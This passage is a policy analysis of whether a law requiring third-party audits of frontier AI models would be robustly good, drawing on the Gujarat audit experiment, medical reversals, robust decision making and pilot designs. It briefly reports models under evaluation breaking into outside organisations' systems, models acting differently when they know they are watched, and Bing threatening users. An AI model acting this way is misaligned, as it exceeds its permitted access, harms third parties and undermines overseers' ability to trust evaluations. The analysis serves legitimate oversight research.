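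Evaluators have now tested AI models for several developers, and company staff have dealt with their findings. A survey could ask both groups how often companies disputed results, and whether evaluators had enough time or ever softened a report. Their answers would be better evidence about how audits work than another poll on whether companies should be audited.

### How much of this carries over to AI

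Duflo and colleagues believe that all third-party audit markets have a conflict of interest, or at least a poor incentive to tell the truth, but they warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The problem has a counterpart in AI, where developers choose their evaluators and can choose different ones next time. The Gujarat results show that this arrangement can corrupt an audit, but they can't be used to conclude that it corrupts 29%, or any other share, of AI evaluations.

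The reform would be harder to copy for AI. Pollution limits are numbers, and a second team with the same equipment can measure the same chimney a few days later. Nobody has an equally clear limit for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Two honest evaluators could test the same model by different methods and reach different answers, so a regulator would struggle to base their pay on accuracy.

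Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, depending on the year, 34 or 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has so few developers, and so few organisations able to test their models, that a random draw would keep producing the same pairs. Frequent changes could also be wasteful, because an evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing.

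Gujarat's auditors also knew how to measure pollution and chose not to report it, whereas an AI evaluator may be completely honest and still miss a dangerous ability. Paying auditors independently can make them report more truthfully, but it doesn't fix methods that don't work. If the main obstacle in AI is that evaluators don't know how to detect dangerous abilities, a reform like Gujarat's would help less than it did with the factories.

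The spot checks are probably the most useful part to adapt. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for keeping inspectors honest, in which the person who hires them secretly changes something and sees whether they report it. A regulator could have a developer plant a known fault in a copy of a model and count how many evaluators find it. This would test competence as well as honesty, but only for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

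The results may also not last. The experiment ran for two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. An AI company has far more money than a textile plant and more to gain from a good report, so anyone checking its auditors would also need to be checked.

### Strong recommendations in medicine

Gujarat is a single case, but medicine has hundreds of practices that experts endorsed and researchers later tested. "Class I" is the strongest recommendation in cardiology guidelines and means that doctors should perform a procedure or give a treatment. *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) compares 11 American guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 with their next versions to see what became of the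 class I recommendations.

The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) summarises the results. Of 619 recommendations, the committees that revised the guidelines kept 495 (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9%), and left out 67 (11%). The share that survived ranged from 15% in one guideline to 94% in another. For 448 recommendations, the guideline also gave the level of evidence:

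| Evidence behind the recommendation | Share that the next version kept |
|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial, or observational data | 81% |
| Opinion | 73.7% |

Expert opinion did fairly well, as nearly three-quarters of the recommendations based on it survived. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that these recommendations had about 3.1 times the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted compared with those backed by several trials. For recommendations based on one trial or observational data, the odds were about 3.5 times as high. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether opinion is better or worse than a single trial, but they do suggest that one trial is a much weaker guarantee than several.

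The 73.7% is not the probability that an expert recommendation is correct, in cardiology or any other field. Some of the opinions that lasted may be mistakes that no one has found, because a committee rarely has a reason to withdraw a recommendation that nobody has tested. Committees may also drop sound advice because a better treatment has replaced it.

Doctors cannot wait for trials of everything. Although cardiology has had decades of large trials, *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, a review of guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that only 3% to 9% of recommendations had the highest level of evidence in the areas where it was scarcest, which included heart-rhythm disorders and general cardiology. Some of the strongest recommendations in cardiology rest on opinion, so it would be unreasonable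 to reject AI audits merely because the support for them is mostly opinion too. But cardiology guidelines usually state the level of evidence behind a recommendation, and a figure such as "98% of experts agree" comes without that information.

### When trials overturned standard practice

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal. It defined a medical reversal as a finding that an established practice is no better than a lesser one, such as an older treatment or no treatment. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

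Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched more widely and found 396 reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers oncology journals from 2009 to 2018. The percentages depend heavily on what goes in the denominator:

| Study | Reversals | As a share of all the trials or articles on medical practices | As a share of those on established practices |
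|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

The last column is the relevant one for endorsed practices, because a trial of a new drug cannot reverse an existing practice. Its rates range from 13% to 40%, and the studies covered different journals and years and used different rules for counting. Herrera-Perez and colleagues, for example, excluded 19 apparent reversals after finding systematic reviews that contradicted them. The studies are also not independent of one another, since Vinay Prasad co-wrote at least the first two.

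A reversal usually means that a practice did not help, and only sometimes that it did harm. National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In the trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite, 10% of patients with stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those without, but 5% of those with stockings had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others. The evidence of harm was stronger, though not conclusive, for machines that perform chest compressions. After a cardiac arrest, 3.1% of patients whom paramedics treated with the machine left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those who received compressions by hand.

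Both practices rested on a plausible account of how they would work. Stockings should keep blood moving, and a machine does not tire as a paramedic does. *The reversal of cardiology practices* (2013) notes that many of the heart therapies that trials overturned had spread widely because of sound physiological reasoning or observational studies. The case for AI audits also rests mainly on an expected mechanism, in which outsiders find faults and companies then fix them. That argument may be correct, but doctors have learned not to treat such arguments as a substitute for trial results.

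Some reversals are doubtful. *how to think about medical reversals* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, is sympathetic to the conclusions of Herrera-Perez and colleagues but questions what qualifies as a reversal. Their list includes yearly mammograms for women in their forties. In the trial, women invited for screening had a 17% lower rate of death from breast cancer, with a margin of error from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. This result did not establish a benefit, but it came nowhere near ruling one out, so it does not show that expert judgment failed.

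### Which practices get tested

The 40% figure covers only the practices these studies examined, though it is most commonly misread to mean that 40% of everything doctors do is useless. Science-Based Medicine, a website on the scientific evidence for medical treatments, points out that researchers are probably more likely to study controversial treatments than well-established ones. Leading journals may also prefer to publish surprising reversals over confirmations.

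Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices. They doubt 100 of them, and 60 of these don't work. They trust the other 900, and 45 of these don't work. The true failure rate is 10.5%. Now suppose researchers run 100 trials, 60 on doubted practices and 40 on trusted ones, and the tested practices in each group fail at that group's overall rate. The trials will find 36 failures among the doubted practices and 2 among the trusted ones, so 38% of the trials will be reversals. That published rate would be close to the one Prasad and colleagues found, even though nearly nine in ten practices work.

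The bias could also run the other way. In a commentary on 35 trials of established practices, of which 16 reversed the practice and 16 reaffirmed it, Prasad, Cifu and Ioannidis (2012) argue that selection does not favour reversals. Funding data give this view some support. Companies were the sole funders of 9% of the reversal studies that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, but industry funds between 35% and 49% of registered trials. A company with a successful product has little reason to pay for a trial that might end its sales, so some doubtful practices may never be tested in a trial.

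Rates from medicine therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that AI audits will disappoint. Future studies of audits will have the same selection problem, because researchers will start with the audits that look suspicious or the companies that let them in, and those may be much worse or much better than the rest.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that it is hard to persuade practitioners to abandon an ineffective medical practice once it is established. Prasad, Cifu and Ioannidis report, for example, that many specialists would not give up vertebroplasty, an operation to relieve pain from broken vertebrae, despite the evidence against it. A legislator who plans to require audits now and correct the law later should likewise expect the firms that sell audits, and the companies that have learned to pass them, to resist the correction.

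### The tests that got out

Audits of the most powerful models have not been in use long enough for a trial. Dangerous capability evaluations, which test for abilities such as breaking into a computer network, have a longer record. In the 2023 survey, no respondent disagreed that AGI labs should run them.

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's disclosure, in July, concerned three organisations, none of which had agreed to take part in a test. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which led to the six-day outside review, also began during an evaluation. Companies ran these tests to protect the public, but the tests harmed people outside the companies.

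The 2023 survey's statement on evaluations was about whether labs should run them, and nothing prompted respondents to consider how a test might harm third parties. They probably also assumed that a test would stay contained. That was a safe assumption for the models of early 2023, which were far less able to act on their own over many steps. Nearly everyone could believe it because nothing had yet happened to contradict it.

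The incidents do not show that evaluations do more harm than good. Evaluators run these tests to learn whether a model can break into real systems, and a company that learns this before release can delay or restrict the model. Without the tests, customers or criminals might have found out first. The companies have not said how many evaluations they ran in total, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a test goes wrong. Three affected organisations would be alarming if the companies had run a few dozen tests, but not if they had run a hundred thousand. Outsiders also cannot tell how many incidents the companies missed or did not disclose.

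Evaluations could cause harms like these and still be worthwhile. In an invented example, an evaluation has a 1% chance of preventing a release that would do 1,000 units of harm, and a 5% chance of causing an incident that does 20 units. On average it prevents 10 units of harm and causes 1, for a net benefit of 9. But the benefit depends on the company holding back the model after a bad result. If the company would release it anyway, the evaluation prevents nothing and still causes 1 unit of expected harm, even though the evaluators did their job.

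Better isolation would reduce this downside, and companies have strong reasons to provide it after these embarrassing incidents. A third-party audit law would also need to cover isolation, because if several outside bodies had to test a powerful model, each would need somewhere safe to do it, and a small non-profit may find this harder to arrange than the company that built the model. Requiring tests to take place in the developer's own facilities would avoid that problem but give the developer more control over what its auditors can do.

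## How a claim of robustness can be tested directly

Whether an intervention is robustly good depends on conditions such as whether a developer would hold back a model that did badly in a test. Researchers can search for such conditions directly instead of asking experts whether they approve of the intervention. They can specify the intervention, look for ways it could backfire, test it against many scenarios, question people who expect different futures, collect forecasts and run a small trial. No one appears to have done all of this for an AI audit law.

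### One law and what it replaces

Researchers can only test a particular law against a particular alternative. Suppose a legislature adopts the following rules, based on AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose:

- The law covers any company that has, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues give this as an example of how to define the most advanced developers.
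- The company chooses and pays an accredited auditor. They disclose their terms, and staff must wait before moving from one to the other.
- For four months before release, the auditor studies samples of logs and training data, examines some of the model's internals, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests.
- The auditor judges whether the company's written case for the model's safety holds up. The regulator sees the full report and the public sees a summary.
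- If the case does not hold up, the company may not release the model until it passes another audit.

The alternative is the voluntary arrangement of autumn 2026, in which companies involve outsiders "where appropriate", as the Frontier Model Forum puts it.

Whether the law is an improvement can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the law is worth 4 more than no outside scrutiny, voluntary testing is worth 3 more, and a government agency with its own testers is worth 7 more. The law is then 1 better than voluntary testing but 3 worse than the agency. An advocate who compares it only with no scrutiny will make it look better than it is.

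The results can also go out of date if legislators amend the law, as California's did with SB 53, or if voluntary practice improves during the study.

### Who would behave worse because of the audit

The law would reduce danger only if the company gives the auditor access, the auditor finds a fault and reports it, the regulator acts, and the company repairs or withholds the model. If any step fails, the law wastes money. It usually does serious harm only if someone behaves worse because the audit exists. The company may relax its own checks, a thief may steal what the auditor saw, a less careful rival may gain ground, or legislators may decide that they have solved the problem. An auditor who wants the next contract makes the first and last of these more likely.

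In sign-reversal analysis, the analyst traces the chain in this way and writes down, for each link, what would have to be true for the law to do more harm than good. This method can only find harms that the analyst thinks of, and few analysts in early 2023 would have thought of a model under test breaking into another company.

Alignment assessments, which check whether a model has tendencies its makers did not intend, can give false assurance. Redwood Research argues that they are less reliable than developers claim. Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous, but was only "moderately confident" in the reliability claim behind that conclusion. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave in ordinary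 use.

A supporter can reply that auditors may add doubt where companies are too confident. Redwood Research notes that METR broadly agreed with companies about the reliability of these assessments but was less certain. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit report to state its level of assurance and the assumptions it depends on. But readers may not notice these qualifications. The case made in Fortune (2026) for the proposed FRONTIER Act is that independent verification could become a "trusted signal" and let insurers cover catastrophic AI risks. Insurers would have to trust the signal to use it, and the more they trust it, the more harm a mistaken pass can do.

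Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may start "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The strongest evidence for this concern is the Gujarat experiment, in which the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the client no longer chose and paid them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead be paid by a regulator's fund or by insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. They don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

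*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps how outside evaluation could compromise a model, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its seven categories include model theft, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen login credentials and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Google supported the project, and companies have an interest in limiting access, but the team aimed to make deeper access safe. They propose controls such as giving evaluators the least access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

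Those controls are less developed than the access they would protect. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software for mutually protected evaluations, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies, which suggests that models are at some risk even without auditors. Nobody has published an estimate of how much risk auditors would add, which is the relevant quantity.

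The four-month audit that this law would require before release could help less careful rivals by delaying the companies that comply. Assessments now rarely last more than a few weeks. If a foreign rival released a similar model without waiting, the company that complied could fall behind by more than the three months that the law uses to define the frontier. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 warned of unintended consequences for American competitiveness, though they were discussing the whole bill.

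The effect of the delay depends on who the rivals are. Brundage and colleagues know of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release. In the United States, they found that some developers engaged with outside assessors much less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic did, so a compulsory audit would remove an advantage that the less careful developers now have. In the panel survey by Saeri and colleagues, the average expert saw a 16.6% chance that a race between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if people carried on as before. A delay could slow that race or give the lead to whoever did not have to wait.

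An audit law could displace stronger rules, because a legislature that has just passed one may be less willing to pass anything stricter. Manheim and colleagues raise a similar worry about industry-led audits. Survey results could contribute to this. Uuk and colleagues also asked experts about risk or capability limits, set by a third party, that would trigger an immediate halt. Between 51% and 78% agreed that such limits would be effective, compared with 62% to 87% for audits. A politician with time for only one bill could choose audits because of those figures, though a halt might do more.

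Companies worry about the opposite effect, that reporting duties will lead to stricter regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that this happens but argue that it should happen only if the evidence persuades policymakers to go further. If they are right, audits would make stricter regulation more likely when the findings are bad. No one has measured which effect is larger.

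| Possible harm | The law does net harm if | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance | A pass makes companies or officials drop checks that worked better than the audit | Doubts about reliability; no measurements of reliance on AI audits | Comparing companies' own checks before and after a pass |
| Capture | Auditors report what clients want and others believe them | Strong from Gujarat's factories; indirect for AI | Assigning auditors at random, with blind spot checks |
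| Leaks | The extra theft that audits allow outweighs the faults they find | A map of the risks, but no published rate | Incident records and staged attempts to steal a decoy model |
| Delay | Uncovered rivals gain enough ground to make AI more dangerous overall | Arguments on both sides | Forecasts of release dates, then comparison with events |
| Displacement | The law prevents a better one from passing | Arguments on both sides | Tracking why legislators reject stricter bills |

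### Many futures instead of one forecast

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making after disagreements in the 1980s about combat simulations. The simulations were detailed, but even their advocates would not use them to predict the 1982 Falklands war. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method as a way to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

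Analysts first agree on the goals, the possible actions, the uncertainties, and a model that links them. They use the model to test each action in many plausible futures and record where it misses the goals. A computer can then search the results for conditions the failures share. The analysts use those conditions to revise the action, then test it again.

An early RAND study compared four climate policies: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, and the tax and subsidies together. Its model had thirty uncertain inputs. The researchers chose 1,611 sets of input values that all reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000 but led to emissions in the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination generally did best, but the tax alone did slightly better where climate damage was small or new technology would spread easily anyway. This comparison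 varied only a few of the inputs, so the researchers had a computer search the rest for plausible counter-examples, and it found none.

Nobody could do the same for audits yet, because there is no equivalent history to check a mathematical model against. A very simple one can still show which quantities to examine. Let *h* be the share of dangerous AI models that companies would hold back without the law, *d* the share that the auditor catches, and *r* the share of models companies would have held back that they release once those models pass the audit. Without the law, the share of dangerous models released is 1 − *h*. With it, the share is (1 − *d*)(1 − *h* + *hr*), assuming that the auditor is equally likely to catch models the company would have held back and those it would have released.

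Suppose companies would have held back half of the dangerous models and the auditor catches 40%. If a pass makes companies drop all their own caution, 60% of dangerous models get out instead of 50%. If they drop half of it, 45% get out. The auditor has to catch more than the following shares for the law to reduce danger:

| Share that companies would hold back anyway | They keep all their caution after a pass | They drop half of it | They drop all of it |
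|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 70% | 0% | 54% | 70% |

The law is therefore hardest to justify for the most careful companies, because an audit can replace good checks with worse ones. Testing each of the table's nine cells with auditors who catch 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of dangerous models gives 36 scenarios. The law reduces danger in 27 of them. In the other nine, companies relax after passing an audit.

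The calculation can also include the harm from delay. Suppose one new AI model in ten is dangerous, releasing a dangerous one does 1,000 units of harm, and the four-month wait does 15 units of harm per AI model, including any ground lost to less careful rivals. The law then does more good than harm in only 17 of the 36 scenarios.

These failures suggest ways to amend the law. It could require companies to complete and publish their own tests before the audit begins, so that passing the audit cannot replace them. If this worked perfectly, only the 12 scenarios in the first column would remain, and the law would do good in eight of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend timing checks to match the speed of change, reviewing governance and security culture once or twice a year and new releases separately. If doing the slow work in advance also cut the loss from waiting from 15 units to 5, the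 amended law would do good in all 12.

That is a much better result, but it doesn't show that the amended law is robustly good. The model leaves out leaks and displacement. It also assumes that auditors catch at least 20% of dangerous models, and the law would fail again if they caught 15% where companies already held back 70%. A stress test can disprove a claim of robustness by finding one plausible failure, but a clean result is only as reliable as the model and the ranges the analysts chose.

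### Asking people who expect different futures

People who disagree about AI can identify ways an intervention could fail that a model leaves out. A research team could recruit people who expect an AI takeover, people who think AI will change society slowly, people most concerned about discrimination and surveillance, and developers who fear that regulation will entrench the biggest companies. Each would read the exact text of the law and, before seeing anyone else's answer, write down how it would help or harm and what would change their mind.

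The experts' reasons matter more than how many of them support the law. If the takeover group favours the law because testers can spot a scheming model, and the discrimination group favours it because testers can spot bias, both groups are relying on the testers. The team could then ask everyone to suppose that testers miss most serious faults, and see who still supports the law. A group that does, perhaps because interviews with staff would deter careless management, has a reason that doesn't depend on testers catching those faults.

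Joint authorship does not provide this information. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists as co-authors both Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has written about extreme AI risks, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, but it states that authorship does not imply endorsement of all its claims. A Delphi panel is not enough either, since Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who agreed on how bad a risk was may have imagined different causes.

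Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that persist. Two people who disagree design a study together and say in advance which result would favour each side. Kahneman and Klein's joint paper on intuition shows that opponents can reach an agreement more useful than either side's original position. For example, a supporter and a critic of audits might disagree about whether companies relax after passing one. They could compare the staff hours companies spend on safety tests before and after their first audit, and decide in advance how large a drop would count as relaxing.

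The team would have to look for some of the best critics outside the field, for instance among former inspectors from industries where audits failed, and pay them. Even then, a shared mistake could go unnoticed, so the team would still need to look for failures after reaching agreement, though in fewer places.

### Forecasts that events can check

Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's probabilities as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated real-world frequencies. Forecasts of measurable events can show how good the experts' judgment is. A forecaster would answer each question twice, once assuming the law passes and once assuming it does not. Useful outcomes to forecast include how many models a regulator blocks, how long companies wait between finishing a model and releasing it, and whether anyone steals material from an evaluator. The difference between the two answers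 is the forecaster's estimate of the law's effect.

Pairs of forecasts, one assuming an AI audit law passes and the other assuming it does not, are easy to misread because incidents can affect whether legislators pass the law. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident next year, and that legislators would pass the law with 80% probability after an incident and 10% otherwise. A forecaster who believes the law has no effect should then put the chance of an incident next year at 67% if the law passes and 5% if it does not. Read as estimates of the law's effect, these forecasts would wrongly suggest that audits cause serious incidents. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for forecasts shortly before a close vote and counting only incidents that happen after it.

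The choice of outcome can also mislead. If auditors look harder than companies did, disclosed faults will rise even as models get safer, so a count of disclosures would make a good law look bad. Rare catastrophes are an even worse measure, because forecasts of 2% and 0.2% will both look right in almost every year. Half of the forecasts can also never be checked, because some assume the law passes and others assume it doesn't, and only one of those will happen.

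Forecasts are most useful for near-term steps in the causal chain. If critics and supporters of an audit law both predict that auditors will block fewer than one model in fifty, they agree on an important effect of the law, even if they disagree about whether the audits are worth having. If their predictions differ, the share of models blocked will show whose view of auditing was more accurate.

### A pilot with a way to fail

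Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators have already piloted AAL-1 with developers. The researchers expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if people invested in ways to protect companies' secrets. A pilot tests robustness only if somebody states beforehand what result would count against the law, because otherwise supporters can describe almost any outcome as a useful lesson.

For this law, one such result could come from a pilot in which a regulator has developers hide 20 known faults in copies of their models. The regulator would announce beforehand that it will not make the audits compulsory if the auditors find fewer than ten. The threshold is ten because, if companies already hold back half of dangerous models and drop all their caution after a pass, auditors must catch more than half for the audits to help. Assuming the faults are independent, auditors who catch 30% of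 such faults would still find at least ten about 5% of the time, and auditors who catch 70% would find fewer than ten about 2% of the time. The pilot can therefore distinguish poor auditors from fairly good ones, but it can't reliably distinguish a 45% catch rate from a 55% one.

The regulator could add a second stopping condition, such as an auditor's account staying open after the audit ends, which Hurel and colleagues list as a security failure. It could also randomly choose whether the company or a public fund pays for each audit, then compare how many planted faults auditors report under each arrangement.

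The pilot would look better than the law for several reasons. Volunteers are likely to be the more careful companies, and companies tend to behave better when they know the results matter. According to Brundage and colleagues, some developers decline to promise that they will not train on evaluators' tests, so models could do well in a second round because they were trained on the tests from the first. A pilot with three companies also cannot show whether rivals abroad gain ground or legislators lose interest in stronger rules, since both depend on the law being in force.

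### Whether the bar is too high

The six methods together could take years. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure, or that have not happened yet, leave little evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was lost on its tenth. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and an opponent of audits could use "not shown to be robustly good" in the same way.

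Their remedy depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They think a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules produce information. Their list of fifteen measures not to delay includes independent risk assessments, with a report on access, methods and findings. In February 2025 they judged that none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed fully required such assessments.

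They also claim that process regulation often lacks "substantial downside", which comes close to calling it robustly good. Their example is a duty to register large models with the government, where the worst they expect is some unnecessary paperwork. That is persuasive for registration but less so for the audit law, which combines both kinds of rule, since examining a model is process regulation and blocking its release is substantive regulation. Even the examination could do harm if companies became less careful after a good report.

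The complaint also has a mathematical version. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on climate economics, describes decisions made under max-min, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, as often too conservative. Robust goodness is stricter, because it requires an intervention to beat the alternative in every plausible scenario. The invented audit law with payoffs of +10, +5 and −40 fails both tests, and so does the milder version in which false reassurance does only 1 unit of harm. Min-max regret is the rule of choosing the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Under that rule the milder law should pass, because passing it could fall short by at most 1 unit, while rejecting it could fall short by 10.

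So a legislature should not wait until a law is robustly good. It can act on its best guess, as long as it does not call the law a safe bet. Leaving audits voluntary is not robustly good either, since the law reduced danger in 27 of the 36 scenarios. An opponent who demands proof that the law is robustly good should have to prove the same about voluntary audits.

Whether this reply is enough depends on whether the legislature can correct a mistake. Suppose the original payoffs, which average +4, accrue every year for ten years, and a two-year study would reveal which scenario is true. Passing the law at once and never revisiting it yields 40 units on average. Waiting for the study and passing the law only if it does good yields 64. Passing it at once, studying it while it runs and repealing it if it proves harmful yields 72. But if legislators would repeal a harmful law only with probability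 *q*, this last option yields 40 + 32*q*, which is better than waiting only if *q* is above 75%.

Resistance from people with a stake in the audits makes such a high *q* doubtful. An expiry date would help, since supporters would then have to win a vote to keep the law. Publishing the failure conditions in the law would also help, for instance by stating that the release rule lapses if auditors miss half of the planted faults. Without such provisions, "act on the best guess" can amount to a permanent commitment, and demanding evidence beforehand is more reasonable than Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell allow.

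Repeal also cannot undo losses that have already happened, such as the theft of a model, though it can end a reporting duty that misleads people. The law could therefore start with outside assessments and published reports, and add the deeper access and the power to block a release only after a pilot.
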